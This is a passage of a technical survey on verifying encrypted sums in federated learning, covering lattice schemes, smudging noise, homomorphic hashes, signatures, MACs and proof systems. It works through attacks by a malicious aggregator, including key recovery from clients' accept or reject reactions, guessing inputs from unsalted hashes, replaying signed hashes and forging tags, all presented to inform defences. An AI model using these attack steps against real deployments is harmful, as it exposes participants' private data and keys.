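The same idea works on a correctly computed sum. Suppose the total is 20, which is 804 before rounding, and one key coefficient $s$ is 0 or 1. The aggregator adds 12 to both numbers of the ciphertext, which adds $12 + 12s$ to the decrypted value. If $s = 0$, the clients get 816, which still rounds to 20. If $s = 1$, they get 828, which rounds to 21. In a real ciphertext with thousands of coefficients, the aggregator adds the first 12 in $12 + 12s$ only at the position it wants to test. Every other position changes by 0 or 12 and still rounds correctly.

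A client that only checks for absurd values won't notice that 20 has become 21. One that checks the total exactly will.

### When the check is the signal

Several ways of verifying an aggregator's work require the client to decrypt the total, compare it with a fingerprint or tag, and abort if they don't match. This check is more sensitive than the range check in the CKKS attack, because changing a single entry by 1 triggers it. If the aggregator can see the client abort, it may be able to learn the secret key.

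This inference is consistent with the two main analyses, although neither group tested it on a federated learning system. Viand and colleagues found that existing integrity schemes are secure at most against a server that learns whether its proof passed, not one that learns whether decryption failed. Bian and colleagues say that verifiable encryption would remove that signal by rejecting any ciphertext that lacks proof of an approved computation. The danger therefore comes from checks on decrypted values, because a check on the ciphertext gives the server the same answer whatever the key is.

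With a single client that reacts once per round, the aggregator would need 6,832 rounds to recover a key with $N = 2^{12}$, far more than most training runs have. But if 32 clients share the key and the aggregator sends each a different ciphertext, it gets 32 answers per round and needs about 214 rounds. Around 60% of those answers would be rejections, which a consortium should notice. It might miss a shorter attack, though, and Peng warns that recovering even part of the key can make the rest much easier to find.

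Checking after decryption has another weakness if the server can multiply hidden values. *Verifiable homomorphic encryption* schemes of one kind hide the answer as the value of a polynomial $F$ at 0, and check its value at a secret point $\alpha$. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes how a server can return

$$H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) - G(Y)) \cdot Y^{\varphi(t)}$$

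where $G$ contains a false answer and $\varphi(t)$ is an exponent for which $\alpha^{\varphi(t)} = 1$. At $\alpha$, $H$ equals $F$, so the check passes. At 0, it equals $G$, so the client accepts the false answer. The server never needs to learn $\alpha$.

### Checking first and reacting quietly

The most thorough defence is to verify the ciphertext before decrypting it. Under the definition Viand and colleagues propose, a scheme must stay secure even if the server can see the decryption of anything that passes verification. A small group of clients can verify the result by adding the ciphertexts again. Larger groups need a proof that the server added them correctly. Bian and colleagues consider such proofs a sound remedy, but one whose overhead is still too high for many deployments.

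A correct proof of computation may not prevent attacks that use decryption failures. Viand and colleagues show that a server with its own private inputs can choose them to make the noise overflow, prove that it computed honestly, and observe that decryption fails. An aggregator that only adds has no inputs of its own, but a colluding client could supply a ciphertext with excessive noise. To prevent this, clients would also have to prove that they encrypted their outputs properly.

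Bian and colleagues recommend a defence with less overhead, in which a client sends the same response whether or not the result passes its check and handles failures internally. In federated learning, a client that rejects a total could warn the other clients over a private channel and keep sending encrypted updates as usual. This works best if the aggregator never sees the decrypted sum, because otherwise it might notice that the updates no longer follow from the model it sent.

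If the clients can't hide their reactions completely, they can limit how many the server sees under one key. Bian and colleagues suggest such a cap, and monitoring for an unusual number of requests or rejections. Changing keys after every rejection would be stricter, but it needn't be slow. In tests by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, the setup of their separate-key protocol took each client less than a second, even with 512 clients.

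### Smudging noise and what it costs

The standard protection for honestly computed results is smudging, in which each key holder adds enough fresh noise to its partial decryption to hide the ciphertext's noise. A widely used rule sets the variance of the new noise to $2^\lambda$ times that of the old, where $\lambda$ is usually 128. The standard deviation is then $2^{64}$ times larger, so the modulus has to grow to leave room for the noise.

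The earlier estimate of 86 bits per number for public-key BFV left out smudging. With smudging, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues needed a 120-bit modulus, or 240 bits per number, for sums of about 20 bits from 32 clients. CKKS is harder to protect because the noise remains in the decrypted result, so it needs a much larger scale to keep the same precision.

Kanpak and colleagues found that they couldn't follow the rule because the required noise would be larger than their system's scale of $2^{45}$ and would erase the answer. Their implementation adds noise only eight times as large as that of a fresh ciphertext. If a server can have the same ciphertext decrypted many times, each time with new noise, it can average the noise out. The number of decryptions needed grows with the square of the noise, so they propose raising the noise to $2^{25}$, which would make the attack impractical and leave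 20 bits of precision.

The added noise also has to be large enough for the worst-case ciphertext noise. Nabokov (2024), in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, recovered CKKS keys from systems that based the amount of added noise on the average ciphertext noise.

One reason for the high overhead is that the strict definition covers every computation the parameters allow. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) favours a relaxed, "application-aware" version for federated learning, where everyone knows in advance that the computation is an average. The relaxed version assumes that the aggregator computes that average, so it doesn't cover an aggregator that adds eleven copies of the same ciphertext.

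Smudging noise does little against crafted ciphertexts. In the reaction attack, a nonzero coefficient produces a value of 4, but the client accepts at most 1. Bian and colleagues calculate that the noise would have to reach at least 3 to hide the difference, and the client would then reject honest results too.

### Cancelling the noise instead

The separate-key protocol by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoids large smudging noise because each client knows its own noise. When the clients decrypt together, each subtracts that noise from its decryption share and adds a small amount of fresh noise.

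In the earlier example, the encrypted total was 525, the clients' noise was 2, −1 and 3, and their decryption shares were 880, 655 and 744. If the fresh noise is 1, −2 and 2, the clients send 879, 654 and 743 instead. Adding these to 525 gives 2801, or 801 modulo 1000, rather than the earlier 804. The old noise of 4 is gone, and the remaining 1 is the sum of the fresh noise, which is independent of the old noise. Fresh noise of ordinary size is enough because the result contains no old noise to mask.

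This doesn't work with a joint public key, because the noise in a public-key ciphertext depends partly on the noise in the public key, which no single client knows in full. Here, clients need to remember only their own noise until the end of the round, and they must use a different random $a$ for every ciphertext under the same key.

In the tests described earlier, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues also timed joint-key encryption with smudging. The times include encryption and decryption by one client, and the aggregator's work for 32 clients.

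| Method | Bits per number | Encryption | Aggregation | Decryption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFV, joint key and smudging | 240 | 6.45 s | 2.44 s | 28.76 s | 37.65 s |
| BFV, separate keys | 42 | 2.56 s | 1.42 s | 2.13 s | 6.12 s |
| CKKS, joint key and smudging | 240 | 12.61 s | 3.13 s | 37.29 s | 53.03 s |
| CKKS, separate keys | 42 | 2.53 s | 1.43 s | 2.34 s | 6.35 s |

Each client's encrypted update shrinks from about 490 MB to 86 MB. The estimated reduction ranges from 13–16 times at very low precision to about 3.3 times at very high precision.

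Their security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, but the design may also resist the attacks on the key described above. Each client computes its decryption share from its own secrets and the agreed $a$, and can do so before the aggregator returns anything. A malicious aggregator can change $b$, which shifts the total by a known amount, but it can't make the clients multiply their secrets by an $a$ of its choice. This holds only if the clients derive $a$ themselves, for example from a shared seed, rather than accept it from the aggregator.

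The aggregator could still learn about the sum from the clients' reactions. If it adds a known amount to the sum and sees whether the clients reject the result as out of range, it learns roughly how large the original sum was.

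## How can clients check a sum with hashes and signatures?

A homomorphic hash lets clients check a sum without downloading everyone's ciphertexts. It turns each client's vector into a fingerprint of a few dozen bytes, and anyone can compute the total's fingerprint from the individual fingerprints. Clients then compare this result with the fingerprint of the total they received.

### Fingerprints that add up

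The hash of a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ of whole numbers is

$$H(x) = g_1^{x_1} \cdot g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_d^{x_d}$$

The numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$, called bases, are public. All the multiplication takes place in a finite group, such as the powers of 2 modulo a prime, so the hash has the same size however long the vector is. Multiplying two hashes adds the exponents of each base:

$$H(x) \cdot H(y) = g_1^{x_1+y_1} \cdot g_2^{x_2+y_2} \cdots g_d^{x_d+y_d} = H(x+y)$$

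Suppose clients hash their vectors modulo the prime 23, using the bases 2 and 3. One client has the vector (1, 2), whose hash is $2 \times 3^2 = 18$. Another has (2, 1), whose hash is $2^2 \times 3 = 12$. The product of the hashes is 216, which is 9 modulo 23, so the sum of the vectors, (3, 3), must also have the hash 9.

| Total the server returns | Its hash modulo 23 | What the clients conclude |
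|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the true total | 9 | accept |
| (4, 3) | 18 | reject |
| (5, 0) | 9 | accept, wrongly |

The false total (5, 0) passes because 3 is a power of 2 modulo 23 ($2^8 = 256 \equiv 3$). The hash is therefore $2^{x_1 + 8x_2}$ modulo 23. Since $2^{11}$ is 1 modulo 23, only the remainder of $x_1 + 8x_2$ after division by 11 matters, and that remainder is 5 for both (3, 3) and (5, 0). A server that knows the exponent 8 can produce as many false totals as it likes.

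The hash is useful only if the server can't find such a relation between the bases. Finding the exponent that turns one base into another is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published an efficient way to solve it in the large groups that real systems use. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, calls the required property collision resistance, which means that no efficient adversary can find two different vectors with the same hash.

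The two problems are closely linked, because a collision shows how the bases are related. The collision $H(3,3) = H(5,0)$ implies that $3^3 = 2^2$ modulo 23, so 3 is 2 raised to the power 2/3. Exponents work modulo 11, where dividing by 3 means multiplying by 4, so this power is $2 \times 4 = 8$. Anyone who could forge totals could therefore also compute discrete logarithms.

A party that computes the bases as powers of one number knows every relation between them. In PriVeriFL, the Paillier system discussed above, a certification authority publishes the parameters of the hash, so clients must trust it not to help the aggregator. It is safer to derive each base from a public text in a way that anyone can repeat, because then nobody learns the exponents.

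The hash also requires exact whole numbers. Paillier and BFV return exact totals, but CKKS might return 20.1 instead of 20, and a correctly computed total would then fail the check unless the clients could first round away all the noise. The entries of the total must also stay below the size of the group. In the toy example, (14, 3) has the same hash as (3, 3) because 14 and 3 differ by 11. Real groups have around $2^{256}$ elements, so totals of model updates stay far below this limit.

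Most of these groups come from elliptic curves, which may be affected by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026. If so, a server could forge totals from then on. It couldn't change totals that clients had already accepted, whereas a broken encryption scheme would also expose old updates.

### VerifyNet, VeriFL and the order of events

A server that can invent the clients' hashes can pass off a false total without finding a collision. To pass off (4, 3), it could claim that the first client's hash was 13, the hash of (2, 2). The clients would multiply 13 by 12, get 18 modulo 23, which is the hash of (4, 3), and accept. Every scheme therefore needs a way to tie each hash to its client and prevent the server from changing it to match a false total.

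VerifyNet, which Xu and colleagues published in 2019, was the first protocol for verifiable aggregation in federated learning, according to Zhou (2026) in *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*. Clients mask their updates with the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues and also send verification data based on homomorphic hashes. The server returns the total with a proof, which each client checks. Wang and colleagues count four message exchanges per training round, during which the clients must also coordinate their keys and masks. Zhou calls the communication heavy and the check slow. *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* later re-examined VerifyNet's security because a real server may collude with others or replay old messages.

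VeriFL kept the four exchanges, but the amount of verification data no longer depends on the model's size. Each client computes one hash of its whole update and sends a commitment, which fixes the hash without revealing it. Once the server has returned the total, the clients open the commitments, multiply the hashes and compare the product with the hash of the total. They also hold secret shares that let them open the commitment of a client that has dropped out.

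VeriFL lets clients check several rounds in one batch, which saves work, but a client may then train for several rounds on a false model before it notices.

### Guessing what a hash hides

On 20 May 2022, VeriFL's first author, Guo, found a flaw in its security proof with the help of Jinhyun So. The hash uses no randomness, so the same vector always gives the same hash. Once the clients open their commitments, anyone who sees a hash can guess the vector behind it and check the guess.

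Suppose an attacker knows that the first client's two scores are each 0, 1 or 2. Only one of the nine possible vectors, (1, 2), has the hash 18, so the attacker can find the scores by hashing all nine. The groups used in practice don't prevent this, because the attacker only has to compute hashes, not reverse them.

A model update with a million entries has far too many possible values for an attacker to try, but scores and counts have far fewer. If a hospital tests a model on 100 patients and reports the count in each cell of a four-cell table, there are 176,851 possible tables, and a laptop can hash them all very quickly. A vector of ten class probabilities, rounded to two decimals and adding up to 1, has about four trillion possible values, which is within reach of a determined attacker. Most predictions put nearly all the weight on one or two classes, so the attacker would try such vectors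 first.

Long vectors are at risk too if the verification data covers them piece by piece. With 1,000 plausible values for each of a million parameters, an attacker who can test parameters separately needs at most a billion guesses. *VerSA* (Hahn, Kim and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated a model recovery attack on the verification mechanism of earlier work. The attack recovered 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours.

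Guo's repair is to hash the masked vectors instead of the real ones. In the example, the first client adds the mask (7, 5) to (1, 2) and the second adds (6, 4) to (2, 1), with all entries modulo 11:

| | Real vector | Mask | Masked vector | Hash of masked vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (1, 2) | (7, 5) | (8, 7) | 6 |
| Client 2 | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | (8, 5) | 16 |
| Total | (3, 3) | (2, 9) | (5, 1) | 4 |

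The server publishes the masked total (5, 1), and the clients check it: $6 \times 16 = 96$, which is 4 modulo 23, the hash of (5, 1). Then they reveal the masks and subtract (2, 9) to get (3, 3). The hashes tell the server nothing new, because it already has the masked vectors. (Real clients also add the pairwise masks described earlier, which keep each vector hidden after the other masks are open.)

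If the second client could choose its mask after seeing the masked total, it could claim (5, 4) instead of (6, 4) and change the result to (4, 3). To prevent this, all clients in the patched protocol commit to the seeds of their masks before anyone sends a masked update or a hash. They sign their hashes together with the round number, and each signs a record of the hashes and commitments it has received before anyone reveals a seed. Guo calls this sequence "commit-publish-unmask".

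The proof covers a malicious server that colludes with some of the clients. If $N$ clients take part and at least $t$ of them must stay to the end, the number of corrupt clients has to be below both $t$ and $2t - N$. With 30 clients and $t = 21$, the protocol tolerates up to 11 corrupt clients. Any two groups of 21 clients share at least 12 members, at least one of whom is honest, so the server can't get two groups to approve different versions of the round.

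Hashing masked values also lets clients check the sum before unmasking it, so they don't risk leaking a key by visibly rejecting a decrypted total. The same idea should work for lattice schemes in which each client has its own key. The aggregator adds the clients' $b$ vectors, so clients could hash those vectors and check the encrypted sum before decrypting it, as long as the aggregator returns the sum without reducing it modulo $Q$.

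### Commitments that combine

LightVeriFL, by Buyukates and colleagues, reduces the work that dropouts cause. Clients need only the product of all hashes, so LightVeriFL recovers the combined hash of all dropped-out clients in one step instead of reconstructing each hash separately.

It uses Pedersen commitments, which multiply the hash by a random power of a further base $h$:

$$C(x, r) = H(x) \cdot h^r$$

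With $h = 13$, the client whose hash is 18 might pick $r = 5$ and commit to $18 \times 13^5$, which is 3 modulo 23. The client whose hash is 12 might pick $r = 9$ and get 13. The commitments multiply to $3 \times 13 = 39$, which is 16 modulo 23. The random exponents add up to 14, and $H(3,3) \times 13^{14}$ is also 16 modulo 23. The clients can therefore check the total if they learn the sum of the exponents, without seeing either exponent.

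Guessing the vector doesn't work against these commitments, because every vector fits a given commitment with some $r$. For example, the commitment 3 fits (1, 2) with $r = 5$ and (0, 0) with $r = 9$.

According to *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* by Bottoni and colleagues, clients in LightVeriFL mask their updates, hash the masked vectors and commit to the hashes. The clients have to exchange the commitments with each other before sending them to the server, and Bottoni and colleagues criticise the extra communication and coordination this requires.

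### PriVeriFL's signed hashes

PriVeriFL avoids the additional exchanges by using ordinary digital signatures. Clients have signing keys with certificates from the certification authority. In each round:

1. Each client converts its parameters to whole numbers and computes their hash.
2. It signs the hash and, separately, the number of its training records, and sends both with the encrypted update.
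3. The aggregator computes the weighted sum and returns it with everyone's hashes, record counts and signatures.
4. Each client checks the signatures, decrypts the sum, and compares its hash with the product of the clients' hashes, each raised to the power of that client's record count.

In the toy example, suppose the first client has one record and the second has two. The weighted sum is $(1, 2) + 2 \times (2, 1) = (5, 4)$, which has the hash $2^5 \times 3^4$, or 16 modulo 23. The clients' hashes give $18 \times 12^2$, which is also 16 modulo 23. If the aggregator gave the second client a weight of 1, it would return (3, 3), and the clients would notice that its hash is 9 instead of 16.

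This adds little communication, since each client receives the same small number of values from every other client regardless of the model's size. A client in a group of 120 checks up to 240 signatures per round. Decrypting before the check doesn't endanger the key here, since Paillier has no malformed ciphertexts.

PriVeriFL appeared two years after Guo's correction, but one of its weaknesses is the same flaw that VeriFL had. The flaw is more exposed in PriVeriFL because clients send their plain hashes to the aggregator, which forwards them to everyone. Anyone can then hash a guess at a client's input and compare the result with the client's hash. Wang and colleagues base their security proof on the false claim that hashes of different inputs are random and indistinguishable.

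The hash would normally be harmless for long model updates, but PriVeriFL's aggregator can often infer nearly the whole update from the digits it can read, as explained earlier. It can then use the hash to check a guess at the whole vector. If two values remain possible for each of 20 parameters, it can test every combination with about a million guesses.

The other weakness is replay. Clients sign the hash without the round number, so the aggregator can replace a hospital's new ciphertexts with those from an earlier round, along with the old hash and its valid signature, and the check will pass. The hospital could recognise its own old hash in the list, but the aggregator can send that hospital a different list. Signing the round number with the hash, as in the patched VeriFL, would prevent this, since clients would reject a signature from another round.

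### Authenticators with a key for each client

Bottoni and colleagues combine the hash and the signature in one object, an authenticator. Their scheme starts from masked sums. Each client has a secret key and posts a public verification key on a bulletin board. It splits its update into columns, computes an authenticator for each column, and sends these to the server with the masked update. The server adds up the updates and merges the authenticators. Anyone can then check a merged authenticator against the total and the verification keys of the clients that took part. The check fails if the server changes the total or adds an authenticator from someone who isn't on the list of participants.

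A trusted party has to generate the public parameters once and can then go offline. Clients don't share any signing secret, so a client that colludes with the server can't forge another client's contribution.

Bottoni and colleagues timed the authenticators, but not the masking, on a machine with 32 virtual processors. A client took 2.8 seconds to compute authenticators for a million parameters. The server took 15 milliseconds to merge the authenticators from 1,000 clients, and each client took about 10 milliseconds to do the check. The check is surprisingly fast, since it also has to process all million entries, and Bottoni and colleagues don't explain why it takes so much less time than computing the authenticators.

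Each authenticator is 0.28 KB regardless of the column's length. With ten columns, a client sends 2.8 KB of authenticators in addition to an update of several megabytes.

How much time the authenticators add to a round depends on the encryption. At the measured speed, they would take about 46 seconds for the 16.4 million numbers in the lattice tests by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, where encryption took 2.6 seconds on a single thread. They would add comparatively little time to packed Paillier, which took 73 seconds to encrypt a million numbers on one thread.

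Like the hash, the authenticators work with whole numbers, so clients have to round their parameters. Bottoni and colleagues measured the effect on three image collections:

| Dataset | Accuracy without rounding | Rounded to two decimals | Rounded to four decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.49% | 91.36% | 97.49% |
| CIFAR | 79.13% | 10.44% | 79.55% |
| Merged FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 88.17% | 43.70% | 88.21% |

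The models were as accurate with four decimals as without rounding. With two decimals, the CIFAR model did about as well as guessing among ten classes, probably because rounding erased most of what the clients had learned in each training round. This fits the objection to PriVeriFL that a client's changes lie largely in the digits that the aggregator can read.

The scheme is called "context-hiding", meaning that a merged authenticator doesn't reveal the individual inputs. But the server also receives each client's own authenticators, and the verification keys are public, so it can check a guessed vector against a single client's authenticator. Guessing a column of 100,000 parameters is infeasible, but guessing a table of counts works as well as it does against a plain hash. Clients that send scores or counts would therefore need to hide their individual authenticators from the server.

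### Faster tags that depend on a shared secret

Raising bases to powers is slow. Message authentication codes (MACs) need only ordinary multiplication, but clients must keep a secret from the server. VERSA, by Hahn and colleagues, takes this approach using only a pseudorandom generator, which quickly stretches a short key into many random-looking numbers. Zhou describes VERSA's check as a linear MAC.

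Eltaras, Sabry and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Verifiable Protocol for Privacy Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, use a linear MAC too, and Zarinjouei (2023), in *On the Completeness of Verifiable Secure Aggregation in the Presence of Dropouts*, spells it out. All clients know a secret number $\alpha$. Client $i$ also has its own key $K_i$ and computes the tag

$$T_i = K_i + \alpha x_i$$

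The server adds up the tags as well as the masked values. The clients know the sum $K$ of all keys and accept the total $X$ if the sum of the tags equals $K + \alpha X$. With $\alpha = 17$ and arithmetic modulo 101, the three scores from earlier could have these tags:

| Client | Score $x_i$ | Key $K_i$ | Tag $T_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 98 |
| 2 | 7 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 63 |
| Total | 20 | 93 | 29 |

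The check gives $93 + 17 \times 20 = 433$, which is 29 modulo 101. If the server returns 25 instead of 20, the clients compute 13 and reject the total. To pass the check, the server would have to add $17 \times 5$ to the sum of the tags, so it would need to know $\alpha$ or guess correctly.

The clients need new keys for every entry in every round. Suppose they reuse the keys for a second entry of the vector, whose total is 13 and whose tags sum to 11. A server that sees the totals can subtract one tag sum from the other, $29 - 11 = 18$, and one total from the other, $20 - 13 = 7$. Dividing 18 by 7 modulo 101 gives 17, and the server can now forge a valid tag for any total.

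Zarinjouei found that dropouts cause a different problem in the scheme by Eltaras and colleagues. The clients receive the key sum $K$ before anyone knows who will finish the round. If the second client then drops out, an honest server returns the total 13 and the tag sum $98 + 63$, or 60. The clients compute $93 + 17 \times 13$, which is 11, and reject a correct result. The two numbers differ by 52 modulo 101, which is the missing client's key. Zarinjouei proposes computing $K$ only after the server has announced who took part. The remaining clients would then use $K = 41$ and get 60, which matches the server's tag sum.

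Tags can also cover a whole vector if a client multiplies each entry by its own secret number and adds up the products. Zhou's tags, which work this way, are 8 bytes long, and computing them for 80,000 parameters took 32 milliseconds on one thread. At that rate, a million parameters would take about 0.4 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the authenticators on 32 virtual processors. Clients in Zhou's design check these tags with the help of a second server, while *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves such checks entirely to the servers.

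### When one client helps the server

Any client that knows $\alpha$ can give it to the server. The server can then add 5 to the total and 85 to the sum of the tags, and the other clients will accept 25 as the total. VERSA's shared secret vector has the same weakness. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note that verification in both VERSA and the scheme by Eltaras and colleagues works only if the server colludes with no user.

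A few hospitals might accept that assumption, as they might accept a shared decryption key, but it is unrealistic for phones.

Some schemes had problems beyond collusion. Luo, Wang and Yan published comments on VERSA in 2023, and Zhou lists VERSA as having known issues. *VOSA* (2022) used encryption to hide individual updates from the aggregator, had each user verify the result, and allowed users to drop out. According to Zhou, it used a server and a separate collector, and Wu and Zhang broke its security in 2024. Zhou mentions no fix.

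Palazzo, Dekker and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Public Verifiability Against Internal Adversaries*, report that two verifiable schemes based on the masking protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues have received security fixes. They also found an apparently new vulnerability in an older design by Leontiadis and Li, where a separate party called the converter helps users authenticate their data. If a malicious user asks the converter to process the value 0 and passes the result to the aggregator, the aggregator can create valid signatures for any total.

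Their own scheme, mPVAS, is designed for an aggregator that colludes with up to $k$ of the users. Leaving out some further masking, user $i$'s signature on the number $x_i$ in round $t$ has the form

$$\sigma_i = \left(u_t^{k_i} \cdot g^{x_i}\right)^s$$

where $u_t$ is a public value derived from the round number, $k_i$ is the user's own key and $s$ is a secret common to all signatures. Multiplying the signatures adds up the $x_i$, and a verifier can check the result against the announced total in constant time. If an aggregator knew $s$, it could multiply the combined signature by $g^{5s}$ and add 5 to the total. So mPVAS splits $s$ into shares, of which $k+1$ are needed, and no user ever has it whole. To sign, each user needs $k$ others to apply their shares, which takes several messages through the aggregator.

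A trusted dealer has to set up the keys and then leave. Afterwards, anyone with the verification key, such as an outside auditor, can check a total. Including the round number prevents replay. Palazzo and colleagues made sure that nobody can verify a single user's signature, because an attacker could use that check to test guesses. PriVeriFL's hashes and the individual authenticators in the scheme by Bottoni and colleagues have this problem.

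mPVAS has each user sign one number at a time, so it suits tables of counts much better than models with millions of parameters. When there are few possible totals, anyone with the verification key can find the actual one by checking each against the combined signature, so a public key lets the aggregator learn the total.

Even a perfect signature scheme can't stop a colluding client from submitting false data. In the scheme by Bottoni and colleagues, the server learns the total and could then ask a colluding client to choose and sign an update that brings the total to any value the server wants. The patched VeriFL prevents this by making clients commit before they see a result, though they can still commit to false data.

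### FOVA: one message and a hidden sum

Most of the schemes above either let the server see the total or need several exchanges with the clients. In *FOVA* (2026), by Zhu, Gong and colleagues, clients send a single message per round and the server never learns the sum. They cite recent research in which a malicious server reconstructed training data from the sum of the clients' gradients, so hiding the individual gradients isn't enough.

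FOVA uses verifiable linearly homomorphic encryption, which makes the evidence part of the encryption. The server can still combine ciphertexts, but the clients get either the correct sum or a rejection. The simplest way to do this would be for each client to encrypt a linear tag together with its value. The server would add up the values and the tags under encryption, and the clients would decrypt the total and its tag and check that they match. Without the secret used to compute the tags, the server could add 5 to the total but couldn't make the matching change to the tag.

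The construction by Zhu, Gong and colleagues needs no cryptography other than Paillier's. It is therefore easy to add to systems that already encrypt with Paillier, and clients avoid the pairings (computationally heavy operations on elliptic curves) that slowed several earlier schemes. The drawback is that both the secrecy and the check depend on the difficulty of factoring.

Each client sends only one message per round, so it can't also send a partial decryption, as clients do in PriVeriFL-B. Every client must be able to decrypt the total alone, so any one of them could reveal it to the server.

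Zhu, Gong and colleagues implemented FOVA on an industrial federated learning framework and measured speedups of up to about a thousandfold over the most similar earlier protocols. This comparison doesn't show how much slower rounds would become for a consortium that already uses plain Paillier. The full guarantee requires every client to take part. They relax the guarantee when clients may drop out, because a dropout looks the same as an omission by the server.

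## How can a server prove that it computed correctly on ciphertexts?

Most of the hashes and tags described above can verify a sum of hidden values but not a product of two. An aggregator has to multiply hidden values if, for example, it filters out suspicious updates or runs a model under encryption. Verifiable computation works for any calculation. The server returns the result with a short proof, and checking the proof should take far less work than redoing the calculation.

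If the proof is about the ciphertexts, clients can check it before they decrypt anything, so a rejection reveals nothing about the secret key. However, producing the proof can take the server tens of thousands of times as much work as the calculation.

### What the server proves

A proof begins with a public statement, such as "ciphertext $c$ is the result of the agreed calculation on ciphertexts $c_1, \dots, c_L$". The server may also use private values, such as intermediate results, called the witness. A proof system is *complete* if clients always accept an honest proof, and *sound* if no efficient server can make clients accept a false statement with more than a negligible probability. It is *zero-knowledge* if the proof reveals nothing about the witness. Cryptographers call a short proof that needs no back-and-forth a SNARK, or a zk-SNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

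Viand and colleagues define soundness for encrypted data using a game that the server wins if the client accepts a ciphertext that decrypts to anything other than the correct result.

A short proof can cover a long calculation because a false result almost never passes a test at a random point. The three lattice ciphertexts from earlier were (871, 417), (529, 250) and (889, 638). If the server adds them without reducing modulo 1000, it gets (2289, 1305). The test turns each pair $(b, a)$ into the single number $b + ra$ modulo the prime 10007, where $r$ is a random number that the server learns only after it has fixed its total. For $r = 2500$, the three ciphertexts become 2643, 5095 and 4776, which add up to 2507 modulo 10007, and the server's total also becomes 2507.

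If the server had returned (2409, 1305) to raise the decrypted sum from 20 to 23, the pair would become 2627 and the test would fail. A false total could pass for at most one of the 10,007 possible values of $r$, and real systems make this far less likely by using primes of about 254 bits. In a non-interactive proof, the server computes $r$ itself as a hash of the statement and its answer, so it can't choose a value that lets a false total pass.

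This test still requires someone to read all three ciphertexts, which takes about as long as adding them. A proof of a sum therefore saves clients work only if the statement being proved refers to the ciphertexts by short hashes or commitments. Clients have to sign those short values together with the round number.

In the federated learning system of Madi, Stan and colleagues (2021), the server computes the weighted average on ciphertexts and returns a formal proof that it did so correctly. *A secure federated learning framework using homomorphic encryption and verifiable computing* describes the system as the first that is secure against an aggregator that spies or falsifies results, provided the aggregator never sees the resulting model.

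In tests by Madi and colleagues on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the protection didn't reduce model quality. They consider the overhead practical at least for organisations with powerful client and server machines.

A server can also prove that it computed a weighted sum correctly without revealing the weights. *Succinctly Verifiable Computation over Additively-Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2026) gives a zero-knowledge proof that a ciphertext results from combining encrypted inputs with private values the server has committed to. An aggregator that weights hospitals by confidential quality scores could use this proof to show that it applied the scores it had committed to.

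### Why ciphertext arithmetic fits proof systems badly

Lattice schemes calculate on ciphertexts modulo $Q$, while proof systems calculate modulo a different number, usually a large prime. To prove that it performed a ciphertext operation correctly, the server has to simulate arithmetic modulo $Q$ using the proof system's arithmetic.

Say it wants to prove that 2289 is 289 modulo 1000. It supplies a quotient and a remainder and shows that $2289 = 2 \times 1000 + 289$. But the proof system checks this equation only modulo 10007, where

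$$2289 = 1603 \times 1000 + 409$$

is also true. A server could therefore prove the false remainder 409, which decrypts to 23 instead of 20. To rule this out, the proof must also show that the remainder is below 1000 and that the quotient is small. These *range proofs* take far more work than the equation itself, and a ciphertext has thousands of coefficients.

For a sum, the server can avoid the problem by leaving the total unreduced, as in the random test above. Multiplications make numbers grow much faster, so the server can only postpone the reduction. Viand and colleagues reduce only when a number is about to outgrow the proof system's prime. With a 60-bit ciphertext modulus and a 254-bit prime, they need one reduction for every four multiplications. If they also split the modulus into two 30-bit parts, the work for reductions falls to an eighth.

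Multiplying two lattice ciphertexts also takes several steps that addition doesn't. Since a ciphertext $(b, a)$ decrypts as $b + as$, the product of two decrypts as

$$(b_1 + a_1 s)(b_2 + a_2 s) = b_1 b_2 + (a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)s + a_1 a_2 s^2$$

Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a result with three parts instead of two, and more noise. The server then has to reduce both the number of parts and the noise, and these are the steps whose correctness is hard to prove.

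| Operation | What the server does | What makes it easy or hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds coefficients | Plain arithmetic |
| Multiplying out | Computes the three parts above | Plain arithmetic |
| Relinearization | Turns three parts back into two with the help of a public key | Breaks numbers into small pieces, which needs range proofs |
| Rescaling or modulus switching | Divides by a constant and rounds | Rounding isn't arithmetic, so it also needs range proofs |
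| Bootstrapping | Refreshes the noise by running decryption under encryption | Combines many of these steps |

### What the proofs cost

Viand and colleagues applied four proof systems to computations in BGV, a close relative of BFV, on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. In the simplest task, the server only multiplied two ciphertexts. In the hardest, it subtracted its own private number from the client's value, squared the result, switched the modulus and added noise to hide its number.

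| Proof system | Server, simplest task | Server, hardest task | Client's check, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof | 0.002 s | 0.014 s | none |
| Bulletproofs | 7,570 s | 8,698 s | 576 s |
| Aurora | 1,555 s | 5,028 s | 106 s |
| Groth16 | 196 s | 634 s | 0.002 s |
| Rinocchio | 0.32 s | 443 s | 0.18 s |

Groth16 proofs are the fastest to check, but they make the server take about 45,000 times as long on the hardest task. The setup for that task takes about 11 minutes, and anyone who knows the setup's secrets can forge proofs. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client and the server run the setup jointly. In federated learning, the clients could run it among themselves, as long as at least one of them doesn't help the server.

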